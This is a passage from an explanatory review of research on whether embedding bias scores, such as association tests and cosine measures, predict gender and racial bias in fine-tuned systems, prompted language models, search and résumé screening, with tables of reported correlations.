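The embedding in the second row has half the gender component of the first, but training can make up for this with a larger weight. In the last row, the system has learned from balanced training data to ignore gender. If contextual embeddings score low because dilution or crowding shrinks the cosines without removing the stereotype, a system trained on them can still learn to use the stereotype.

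### Hundreds of models, no reliable correlation

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested the link between embedding scores and task bias much more systematically, using static embeddings. They counted 34 papers at major conferences since January 2020 that used the association test or its sentence version, but knew of no research confirming that a better score leads to a fairer application.

They trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from those of its letter sequences. They computed the effect size on the association test, then trained a system on the vectors, which they kept fixed, and measured its gaps in precision and recall. The tasks were coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

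To get embeddings with many levels of bias, they reduced and increased it in two ways. One was to remove some stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", from the embedding's training text. The other was to move words in the finished embedding closer together or further apart. They then repeated all the measurements, which gave results for hundreds of trained models.

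No correlation between embedding bias scores and bias in the trained systems held across tasks, languages and embeddings. The clearest result was a moderate positive correlation in coreference resolution with word2vec, but it disappeared with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with the gap in recall was positive when the vectors were moved and negative when the training text was changed. For gender bias in Spanish, there was no positive correlation.

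The choice of embedding could even reverse the direction of the bias. Before any changes, a hate speech detector using fastText was 10 points more precise on hate speech against men than against women, while one using word2vec was 4 points less precise. Both embeddings were trained on Twitter text.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected contextual embeddings to do no better, because more layers and settings would add complications. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not test it.

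### When both measures target the same stereotype

Katô and Miyao (2024) objected in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the two kinds of measure had mostly tested different biases. One of the association tests measures whether mathematics is closer to male words and the arts to female words, while WinoBias checks whether a system takes physicians to be men and secretaries to be women. An embedding could easily have one of these stereotypes without the other.

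They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and took the words for the association test from the task itself. For WinoBias, these were its stereotypically male and female occupations, along with "he", "him", "she" and "her". The table gives the rank correlations between the effect size and the gap in the task:

| Task | Words from the task | Standard word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution (gender) | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
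| Hate speech detection (gender) | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech detection (race) | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

Matching the words raised the correlation from almost none to strong for coreference resolution, but not for hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful. The system has to classify the whole tweet, whereas the association test measures words one at a time. In WinoBias, the system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, which is much closer to what the association test measures.

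The strong correlation probably overstates how well the test would work in practice, because Katô and Miyao changed more than the measure between the two comparisons. For the matched comparison, they also increased and reduced bias using the WinoBias occupations and similar words. For the other, they used career, mathematics, science and arts words. They therefore moved the words that both measures test, which makes the two much more likely to rise and fall together. Embeddings trained by different groups on different texts would differ in many other ways.

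Even when the association test showed no bias, the coreference system still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, or 10 points on the 0-to-100 scale that Zhao and colleagues used. For this reason, Katô and Miyao warn against replacing the WinoBias test with the association test.

### A positive result for BERT

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, avoided cosines altogether. They used BERT's ability to fill in blanks and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in a sentence such as "___ is a programmer". BERT may prefer "he" in such a sentence whatever the occupation, so they divided by the probability of the pronoun when the occupation is also blank:

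$$\text{association}(\text{he}, \text{programmer}) = \log \frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{“\_\_\_ is a programmer”})}{P(\text{he} \mid \text{“\_\_\_ is a \_\_\_”})}$$

The bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.1 when the occupation is "programmer", and 0.4 and 0.2 when the occupation is blank. "He" is then six times as likely as "she" with the word "programmer" and twice as likely without it. The word therefore accounts for a factor of 3, and the bias score is log 3, or about 1.1.

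Kurita and colleagues found significant associations in BERT in all five of their tests with this probability-based score, including the control with flowers and insects, but in none with the cosine-based one. For careers and families, the effect size was 1.13 with probabilities and 0.50 with cosines. So BERT's low cosine score was not evidence that it lacked the stereotype.

Kurita and colleagues then trained a small network on BERT's vectors to decide whether a pronoun refers to one of two people or to neither. The training set had 1,000 pronouns of each gender, and about 10% of each referred to neither person. On average, the network gave "neither" a probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones. They attribute the difference to BERT because the training set was balanced, but the passages about women and men may still have differed in difficulty.

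The bias score also weakly predicted where the difference would appear. Kurita and colleagues scored each passage by how male its topics were. This score had a rank correlation of 0.207 with the probability that the network would link a female pronoun to neither person. That accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks, although their introduction calls the two "highly correlated". The tiny p-value shows only that the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance.

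The result also concerns passages within a single model. It suggests that BERT's stereotypes affect which passages cause problems, but not that a model with a lower bias score would make a fairer system.

### Nineteen contextual models

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For each model, they computed how much Guo and Caliskan's contextual association test and Kurita and colleagues' score varied between groups. They did the same for two toxicity detectors trained on the model and for the toxicity and sentiment of text it generated.

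If the two kinds of measure agreed, models with larger differences between groups on one would also have larger differences on the other. For gender, this was mostly not the case:

| Measure of task bias | Correlation with the association test | Correlation with Kurita and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection, online comments | −0.12 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity detection, hate speech data | −0.12 | 0.10 |
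| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | −0.28 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | 0.54 |

Some correlations for race were higher, up to 0.73, and several for religion were clearly negative. Cao and colleagues also tried StereoSet, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an anti-stereotyped one. Its correlations with stereotypes in generated text ranged from −0.32 to 0.10.

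Cao and colleagues also suspected that the measures captured different biases, because the association test used pleasant and unpleasant words, whereas most of the tasks concerned toxicity. When they replaced these words with toxic and non-toxic ones, the correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender. But the correlations with the two toxicity detectors, which had been trained on top of the model, rose only to 0.04 and 0.17.

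The sample was also small, with only 12 models, because seven of the original 19 were unsuitable for generating text. At that size, a correlation has to be above about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. Katô and Miyao add that none of the 19 models had been debiased, so the sample may not have covered a wide enough range of bias.

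### Measuring the model after training

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov measured bias in the embedding after fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of a task and changes the vectors it produces. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on ordinary training data and on versions of that data with less gender bias, for instance with names and gendered words removed.

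They then compared how well two measures of the resulting vectors tracked task bias. The measures were the contextual association test and compression, a score from description length probing that is higher when gender is easier to extract. For each measure, they computed R², the share of the variation in task bias explained by a straight-line fit to that measure.

| Task and measure of bias | R² for compression | R² for the association test |
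|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution, gap in F1 | 0.821 | 0.246 |
| Coreference resolution, total gap in recall | 0.817 | 0.297 |
| Occupation prediction, total gap in recall | 0.049 | 0.022 |
| Occupation prediction, total gap in precision | 0.150 | 0.031 |

Compression predicted bias in coreference resolution far better than the association test did. But the high R² comes largely from the difference between two groups of models. Models trained with gender-swapped examples had a compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points, while the others had a compression of about 2.0 and a gap of about 7. The result shows that compression can detect this kind of training, but not that it can rank models with similar amounts of bias.

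In occupation prediction, where the system has to name a person's job from a short biography, compression at first predicted bias poorly, partly because some of the debiasing was superficial. Removing biographies from the training data to leave equal numbers of men and women in each occupation made the gaps in recall follow occupational stereotypes much less closely. Their correlation with the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.76 to 0.32. Compression fell only from 4.12 to 3.57, so gender was still easy to extract.

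Orgad and her colleagues then kept RoBERTa fixed and retrained only the final layer, which turns its vectors into an answer, on the original data. The correlation went back up to 0.70. The fine-tuned vectors had kept enough gender information for the stereotype to return, and only the final layer had stopped using it. In another experiment, they trained only the final layer on the balanced data, without ever fine-tuning RoBERTa. The correlation fell to 0.15, although the vectors had not changed.

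After retraining, compression correlated more strongly with most of the occupation measures. The highest R² was 0.567, for a measure of whether the system's answers are equally reliable for women and men. This suggests compression is a better indicator of what bias could return than of how a finished system behaves.

Even this relationship depended on the text used to measure compression. The R² of 0.567 came from probing biographies in the same test set as the task. When Orgad and Belinkov measured compression in the same models with WinoBias sentences instead, R² fell to 0.025. They found no correlation with their other measures of bias in occupation prediction either.

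With biographies, the probe predicts the gender of the person described, but with WinoBias it predicts the stereotypical gender of an occupation, because the researchers hide the pronoun. The drop therefore reflects both the change of text and the change in what the probe predicts. Still, a researcher who measures an embedding on Reddit comments or news sentences should not expect the score to predict bias in a system that reads biographies.

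### Does fine-tuning overwrite the bias?

Fine-tuning can change an embedding so much that its earlier score no longer describes it. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on occupation prediction lowered its compression on the biographies from 10.12 to 4.12, meaning that gender became harder to extract. In coreference resolution, fine-tuning raised compression from 0.96 to 1.98, making gender easier to extract.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether bias from pretraining (the general training that comes before fine-tuning) carries over into tasks. They changed RoBERTa's bias, then fine-tuned it to predict occupations from more than 400,000 biographies or to detect toxicity in almost 130,000 comments. In some versions, they removed a bias direction from the vectors or added random noise. In others, they replaced all of RoBERTa's weights with random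 numbers, erasing what it had learned in pretraining.

Task bias hardly changed. At every level of debiasing, the system was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons whose biographies used "he" as those whose biographies used "she". The version without pretraining had much the same pattern of bias across occupations as the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.93, so the pattern must have come from the biographies.

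In the original RoBERTa, the bias score for each occupation nevertheless had a correlation of 0.43 with that occupation's bias in the task. Steed and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes that appear in both training texts. If men dominate surgery in both Wikipedia and the biographies, the two kinds of bias will match even if neither causes the other. In a regression that included the share of women in each occupation's biographies, this share accounted for almost all of the task bias.

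Steed and colleagues found that balancing the number of men and women in each occupation in the training data barely changed the results, which seems to conflict with the large drop that Orgad and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Steed and colleagues had already removed pronouns from the biographies. The remaining bias came from subtler clues in the wording, which balancing does not remove. The two studies also used different measures of bias.

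Pretraining had more influence on toxicity detection. Adding noise to RoBERTa or removing its pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay". The fine-tuning data still mattered more than pretraining.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept their embeddings fixed during training, so the missing correlations in their results can't be due to training overwriting the embeddings. But the trained layers could still learn to rely on gender or ignore it, and the measures often targeted different stereotypes.

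Some evidence supports a causal link. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a method that first fine-tunes a model with a debiasing objective, then replaces its final layer and fine-tunes it again on another task. The paper presents this as an effective way to reduce bias in the second task. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results because the debiasing itself happens through fine-tuning.

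Van der Wal and colleagues also found that changing the bias in their LSTM's fixed word vectors changed the bias in its output. But they did not then train the network on a new task, which could have overwritten the change. Their result shows that a model can use the gender information in its embedding, but not whether it still does after fine-tuning.

### Noise in the task measures

A weak correlation can also mean that the measures are unreliable. Suppose embedding bias and task bias are perfectly correlated, but half the variance in each measure is random noise. The expected correlation between the measures is then only 0.5, which would often fail to reach significance with a dozen models.

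*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* found that intrinsic bias measures for contextual models often disagree, depending on the template sentences and vectors they use. If two measures disagree about a model's bias, they can't both predict its bias in a task.

Measures of task bias can be just as sensitive. Orgad and Belinkov tested the same occupation system on the original biographies and on a version with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between the gaps in precision and the share of women in each occupation was 0.71 on the original biographies and −0.89 on the balanced ones, so the apparent direction of the bias reversed.

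This can happen because precision depends on how common each group is. Suppose a system finds 80% of the nurses of each gender and wrongly labels 10 women and 10 men as nurses. If the test has 90 female nurses and 10 male ones, precision is 72 out of 82 for women, or 88%, but only 8 out of 18 for men, or 44%. If it has 50 nurses of each gender, precision is 80% for both. The precision gap in the first test comes entirely from the numbers of female and male nurses, and neither test has a gap in recall.

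Bias measured in generated text also depends on the generation settings. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete each of five prompts 100 times and used a classifier to detect negative sentences. When they raised the temperature setting from 0.5 to 1.0, which makes the choice of words more random, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. Researchers who used different settings for different models could mistake this effect for a difference between the models.

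### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The studies above mostly used models from 2018 to 2021, but newer work on fine-tuned models has not settled the question. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, fine-tuned LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, on 9,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to predict which articles of the human rights convention a case involved.

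Penalising vectors during fine-tuning for reflecting stereotypes about warmth and competence, two qualities by which people commonly judge social groups, did not reduce the differences in predictions between groups of applicants. A more conventional penalty based on pairs of gendered words did not reduce them either. Both results were averages over five training runs, and accuracy stayed about the same.

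This fits the finding that changing the vectors often does not change bias in the task, though it is only one setting. The judgments have no labels for applicants' gender or ethnicity, so the groups are less certain than in the biographies, and errors in assigning applicants to groups could hide a small improvement.

Other recent results count against the idea that fine-tuning erases earlier bias. *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (2026) examines models that turn recorded speech into vectors. These models work better for some groups of speakers than for others, and fine-tuning them to transcribe speech had a negligible effect on those differences, even with a method meant to improve fairness. The result may not apply to occupational stereotypes in text, because it concerns speech models and how well they perform for each group.

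*Deep and shallow biases in language models* separates the bias in Olmo-3-7B's answers into two parts, which it calls deep and shallow. After the model was trained on example answers, shallow bias rose from 8.0% to 25.0%, while deep bias stayed close to its original 9.8%. In this model, later training added to the bias from pretraining rather than replacing it. But the model was learning to answer questions in general, which is different from fine-tuning BERT to sort biographies into occupations.

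Researchers still disagree about what the older evidence means. The review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that biases tend to carry over when developers fine-tune a model, and recommends debiasing the model first. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) instead concludes that earlier work found no significant transfer through fine-tuning, possibly because the two kinds of measure were too different.

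Papers also differ in how they measure bias. *RobustDebias* (2026) assesses a debiasing method with StereoSet and a similar set of stereotyped sentences, and with the sentence version of the association test, on the assumption that bias in the vectors would spread to tasks without debiasing. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) also measures bias in tasks such as occupation prediction for BERT and GPT-2, but uses only intrinsic measures for three other models, including Llama-3.2-1B.

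None of the correlation studies compares static embeddings with contextual ones. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and Katô and Miyao tested only static embeddings, while Cao and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues tested only contextual ones. The most direct evidence on how ELMo differs from static embeddings is still the 2019 coreference comparison, which covered two systems and had a mixed result. Models can also now be adapted to a task by prompting instead of fine-tuning, and *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that some studies have found a stronger link with prompting.

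## Do the scores predict bias when a model is prompted or used for search?

Fine-tuning can weaken the link between an embedding's bias score and a system's behaviour, because it changes the vectors or how later layers use them. Prompting and search are two common uses of a model that involve no fine-tuning. In prompting, a user describes the task in words and the model responds using its existing weights. In search, a program computes a vector for the query and one for each document, then ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to the query.

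An intrinsic score should therefore predict bias better in both uses, especially in search, where the cosine determines the result. But studies of prompting often measure something other than vectors. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) distinguish measures that use a model's vectors or probabilities from measures that use only its answers. Vectors and probabilities are often unavailable for large commercial models, so some researchers now derive "intrinsic" scores from answers, which are only indirect evidence of whether cosines predict bias.

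### When the cosine determines the order

Suppose an employer searches for an engineer, and the query has the vector of "engineer" from the first section's invented example, (−0.28, 0.96). The first number stands for gender. A woman and a man with equal qualifications have résumés with the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The second row of the table gives every vector a third number, 2, which crowds them together:

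| Vectors | Cosine with the woman's résumé | Cosine with the man's résumé | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| With the shared third number | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The man's résumé ranks first in both rows, even though crowding lowers direct bias by more than halving the cosine of "engineer" with the gender direction, from −0.28 to −0.13. The size of the gap between the two applicants' scores matters only if the program uses a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.9, for example, it would reject the woman in the first row and accept both applicants in the second.

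If résumé vectors differ a lot because of experience and writing style, those differences determine more of the search ranking and gender determines less. A low bias score can therefore mean less biased rankings if it comes from varied content, but it is no protection if it comes from crowding.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, compared association scores with search results directly. They tested BLIP-2 and two sizes of CLIP, models that place images and texts in the same space, so that a photograph can be the query and texts the documents. One experiment had four steps:

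1. Take 1,000 photographs of faces from one group, such as Black women.
2. For each photograph, subtract its average cosine with 25 very negative words from its average cosine with 25 very positive ones, and divide by the standard deviation of these cosines. Each word stands in a neutral sentence such as "This is the word happy."
3. Retrieve the 500 closest sentences from a collection of about 20,000, and average how positive people had rated their words.
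4. Calculate the rank correlation between the association score and the average rating across the 1,000 photographs.

Ghate and colleagues did this for six groups, and also used texts to search for images. The correlation averaged 0.83 over 114 analyses. Of these, 42 were baseline tests, such as checking whether pleasant scenes retrieve pleasant words, but the four experiments on bias had similar averages, between 0.78 and 0.91.

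We would expect a high correlation from this design, because the association score uses a photograph's closeness to 50 words and the search ranks thousands of words by closeness in the same space. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the link may seem intuitive, but they found that its strength varied. In one text-to-image experiment with BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men.

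The correlation is also across photographs within a single model. It shows that the score can predict which faces will retrieve negative words, but not that a model with a lower average score will produce fairer results than another. Comparing ELMo with word2vec requires the score to predict differences between models, and three models are too few to test whether it does.

### Ranking job applicants

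Software can rank résumés in the same way. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated choosing job candidates by searching with text embedding models. According to their later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), some of the systems discriminated significantly by gender and race, especially against Black men. Because this kind of audit measures outcomes directly, it shows that embeddings can produce biased rankings, but it doesn't show whether an association test would have identified the worst models in advance.

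*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) examines nine text embedding models in a system that scores candidates from their biographies. All nine contained substantial gender information, and removing gendered words from the biographies did not eliminate subtler clues to gender.

Which embedding model was fairer depended on the set-up. In one set of results, the gender gap in recall among the top 100 candidates was 15 percentage points for OpenAI's larger embedding model and 9 for its smaller one. In another set, the gap was 11 points for the larger model and 25 for the smaller. This system learns to score candidates from the vectors instead of ranking them by cosine, so training can again change how much gender affects the scores.

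### Prompts about the same sentences

*Bias after Prompting* uses the same metric for both the model and the task, which avoids the mismatch in many earlier correlation studies. It tests four models (Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B) on 3,160 sentences from WinoBias. For each of 40 occupations, the bias score is the difference between how often the model links the occupation to a male pronoun and how often to a female one.

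The intrinsic version of the score comes from the model's predictions of the next words. The prompted version comes from its answers to a multiple-choice question, asked either on its own or after three worked examples. Across the 40 occupations, the two versions correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. When Llama 3 8B had to reason step by step before answering, the correlation was at least 0.97.

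These correlations show that each model stereotyped much the same occupations in both settings. They do not show that the bias was equally strong. If prompting halved the score of every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. The average absolute scores, in percentage points, did change:

| Model | Intrinsic | Question alone | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
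| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | unclear | 29.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |

The paper gives Mistral 7B exactly the same results as Llama 3 8B for the question alone, apparently by mistake, so one value is unclear.

Llama 3 70B had the least bias throughout, but the order of the other three models changed. Llama 3 8B had the most intrinsic bias, but when the models were given three examples, it was less biased than Mistral and Falcon. The intrinsic score predicted very well which occupations a model would stereotype, but was less good at predicting which model would be most biased.

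Most of the reduction came from sentences where grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to. Llama 3 8B's bias on these sentences fell from 27.7 to 7.3 points when the model answered the question alone. Its bias on ambiguous sentences rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7.

A prompt can also override the pattern by influencing how the model uses what it has learned, without changing any weights. When the prompt for Llama 3 8B began with a statement that contradicted the stereotype, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, average bias fell from 27.8 to 9.3 points and its correlation with intrinsic bias became −0.47. A stronger version, with "all" instead of "most", also reversed the correlation in Llama 3 70B and Mistral, but in Falcon it remained at 0.87.

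*Bias after Prompting* reports strong correlations for some other attributes too, including at least 0.98 for age on a question-answering benchmark. The age correlation uses only two groups, old and not old, over five runs. With two groups, the correlation will be close to 1 or −1 whenever the runs give similar results, so 0.98 is much less impressive than it would be across 40 occupations.

Both versions of the score depend on the model's outputs about the same sentences. The study is good evidence that stereotypes from earlier training survive prompting, but it doesn't measure cosine similarity, so it cannot show whether direct bias or the association test would have predicted the same results.

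### From word associations to decisions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, did include vectors, but their main measure uses the model's answers. They give a chat model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about weddings and offices, and ask it to write one of the names next to each word. The score is the share of Julia's words that concern weddings plus the share of Ben's that concern offices, minus 1. If 3 of Julia's 7 words concern weddings and 6 of Ben's 7 concern offices, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. An even split gives 0 and a complete stereotype gives 1.

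In the matching decision task, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. But on an established benchmark of ambiguous questions, it had correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information.

Bai and colleagues compared the word-list score with association scores from OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small. The two correlated at 0.36 across individual prompts and at 0.72 after averaging by category. The word-list score predicted GPT-4's decisions better. A one-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7.

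The comparison put the embedding at a disadvantage. Its vectors came from a different model, so they could not reflect associations specific to GPT-4. GPT-4 also completed the word list and made the decision in a single prompt, so its list could influence its decision. The study shows only that another model's vectors predicted GPT-4's decisions less well than GPT-4's own answers did, although Abramski and colleagues cite it as evidence that measures based on answers predict bias better than measures based on vectors or probabilities.

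A model's answers to one kind of question don't always predict its answers to another, either. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with wealthy families. To measure association, it gave the models a surname and had them divide 100 probability points among outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. To measure decisions, it had the models score 192 invented candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with different surnames but identical evidence.

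Elite surnames received more high-status points than common ones in all eight models, although the difference was not significant in one. The decisions hardly changed:

| Model | Association: elite minus common (points) | Decision: elite minus common (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.05 |
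| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.03 |

The correlation between association and the raw difference in decision scores was 0.20 across the eight models and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, and neither was significant. With only eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the first figure is weak evidence either way. The models also showed very little decision bias to predict. The individual results are more informative because they show that a model can have a strong association with almost no effect on its decisions.

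The tasks may have left little room for an effect, because each candidate came with four kinds of relevant evidence and, in the main test, the models also received explicit weights for scoring it. In *Bias after Prompting*, too, bias was much weaker when the sentence determined the answer. But without the explicit weights, elite surnames in Abdullah X's study had no significant advantage after correction for multiple tests.

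Even a model's reasoning and its final answer can differ in how biased they are. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured bias in both for five models and found correlations below 0.6 in most cases.

### Reducing the bias first

A correlation can't show whether making a model less biased would make its decisions fairer. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* tests this by changing the model. It asks questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and measures the gap between the probabilities of "women" and "men". Further training then minimises a combination of four terms:

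$$w_1 \log p_s - w_2 \log p_o + w_3 (p_s - p_o)^2 + w_4 D$$

Here *p*ₛ is the probability of the stereotyped answer, *p*ₒ that of the opposite answer, and *D* the change in the model's predictions on neutral prompts. The first term makes the stereotyped answer less likely and the second makes the opposite answer more likely. The third penalises a gap between the two probabilities, and the fourth keeps the model's other predictions close to the original ones. *w*₁ to *w*₄ are the weights of the terms. Without the third term, the training can overshoot. When the researchers used a version of unlearning that lacked it, Gemma gave the opposite answer a probability of practically 1.

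They then used the models to predict employment, income and credit risk from records about people, which they turned into text. In the set-up closest to the embedding question, they kept each model fixed and trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on its vectors. One of their fairness measures is the gap between men and women in the share of positive predictions. The table gives its average over the three datasets:

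| Model | Probability gap before | Probability gap after | Prediction gap before | Prediction gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 | 0.059 | 0.155 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 | 0.092 | 0.146 | 0.141 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 | 0.029 | 0.139 | 0.130 |

The probability gap fell by 85–93%, but the prediction gap fell by only 3–7%. Some of the remaining prediction gap probably comes from the data. The records state each person's sex, and if more men than women in the data have high incomes, even a perfectly accurate classifier will have a prediction gap.

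The small improvements were fairly consistent. Fairness improved in 24 of 27 comparisons with fixed vectors, and in 23 of 27 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model for each task. In the fine-tuned models, the improvement was statistically significant for two of the three fairness measures, but not for the third, the gap in accuracy between men and women (p = 0.089). These tests count only how often a gap shrank, not by how much.

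Changing the model gives better evidence of a causal link than a correlation does, but the unlearning study lacks a control like Kaneko and Bollegala's training with random words. It does not report how predictions change after similar training on questions unrelated to gender. Its intrinsic measure is also a gap between two probabilities. Unlearning changed the vectors along with the rest of the model, but nobody measured whether the cosines became less biased.

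### Ten audits of the same models

All these comparisons judge an intrinsic score by how well it matches bias in a task, but different tasks can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten audits of occupational gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The audits included WinoBias, generated descriptions of people, and forced choices between equally qualified job candidates.

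Eight of the ten audits detected bias. The other two used direct questions about stereotypes, which the models nearly always answered neutrally. The eight audits ranked the models differently from most to least biased. Guey and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. W was 0.07, below the average of 0.12 expected from random rankings.

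Some models scored very differently on WinoBias and the hiring choices. Mistral Large had the strongest male stereotype of any model on WinoBias, with a score of 0.83, but scored exactly 0 on hiring. Qwen3-235B scored only 0.18 on WinoBias but −0.83 on hiring, which is a strong preference for women. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make any of the hiring choices, so Guey and colleagues left it out of the rankings.

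Part of the problem is that each audit had only 12 to 40 questions. To measure reliability, Guey and colleagues checked whether one half of an audit's questions ranked the models like the other half. The highest reliability was 0.57, for WinoBias, and one of the audits that detected bias, BiasLab, had only 0.11. Noise of this kind puts a ceiling on correlations. For two measures with reliabilities *r*ₓ and *r*ᵧ and unrelated errors, it is

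$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_x\, r_y}$$

Even a perfectly reliable embedding score could therefore be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.75 with WinoBias and 0.33 with BiasLab. The reliability estimates are very uncertain because the audits are so short.

Adding six older or smaller models made several audits more reliable, because the models differed more. The reliability of the test with generated descriptions rose from 0.39 to 0.71. The rankings still agreed no better than chance, so Guey and colleagues concluded that the audits probably measure different things. With nine models in the main ranking, W would have had to exceed 0.23 to be significant, so they could have missed weak agreement. They also rebuilt all ten audits without checking their versions against the originals' published scores.

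The audits differed in the direction of bias as well as in ranking. Generated descriptions and WinoBias showed male stereotypes on average, while the forced hiring choices favoured women. The direction also reversed for social class, where the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests a larger set of thirteen models on résumé screening and finds a similar preference for women. Ten models significantly favoured women, by up to 5.8 percentage points. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, approving them 1.9 points more often than women. The paper suggests that later training to make models safer and fairer may explain the preference for women. An association test that links men with careers would suggest a preference for men, so a score that predicted WinoBias results well could still get the direction of hiring bias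 wrong.
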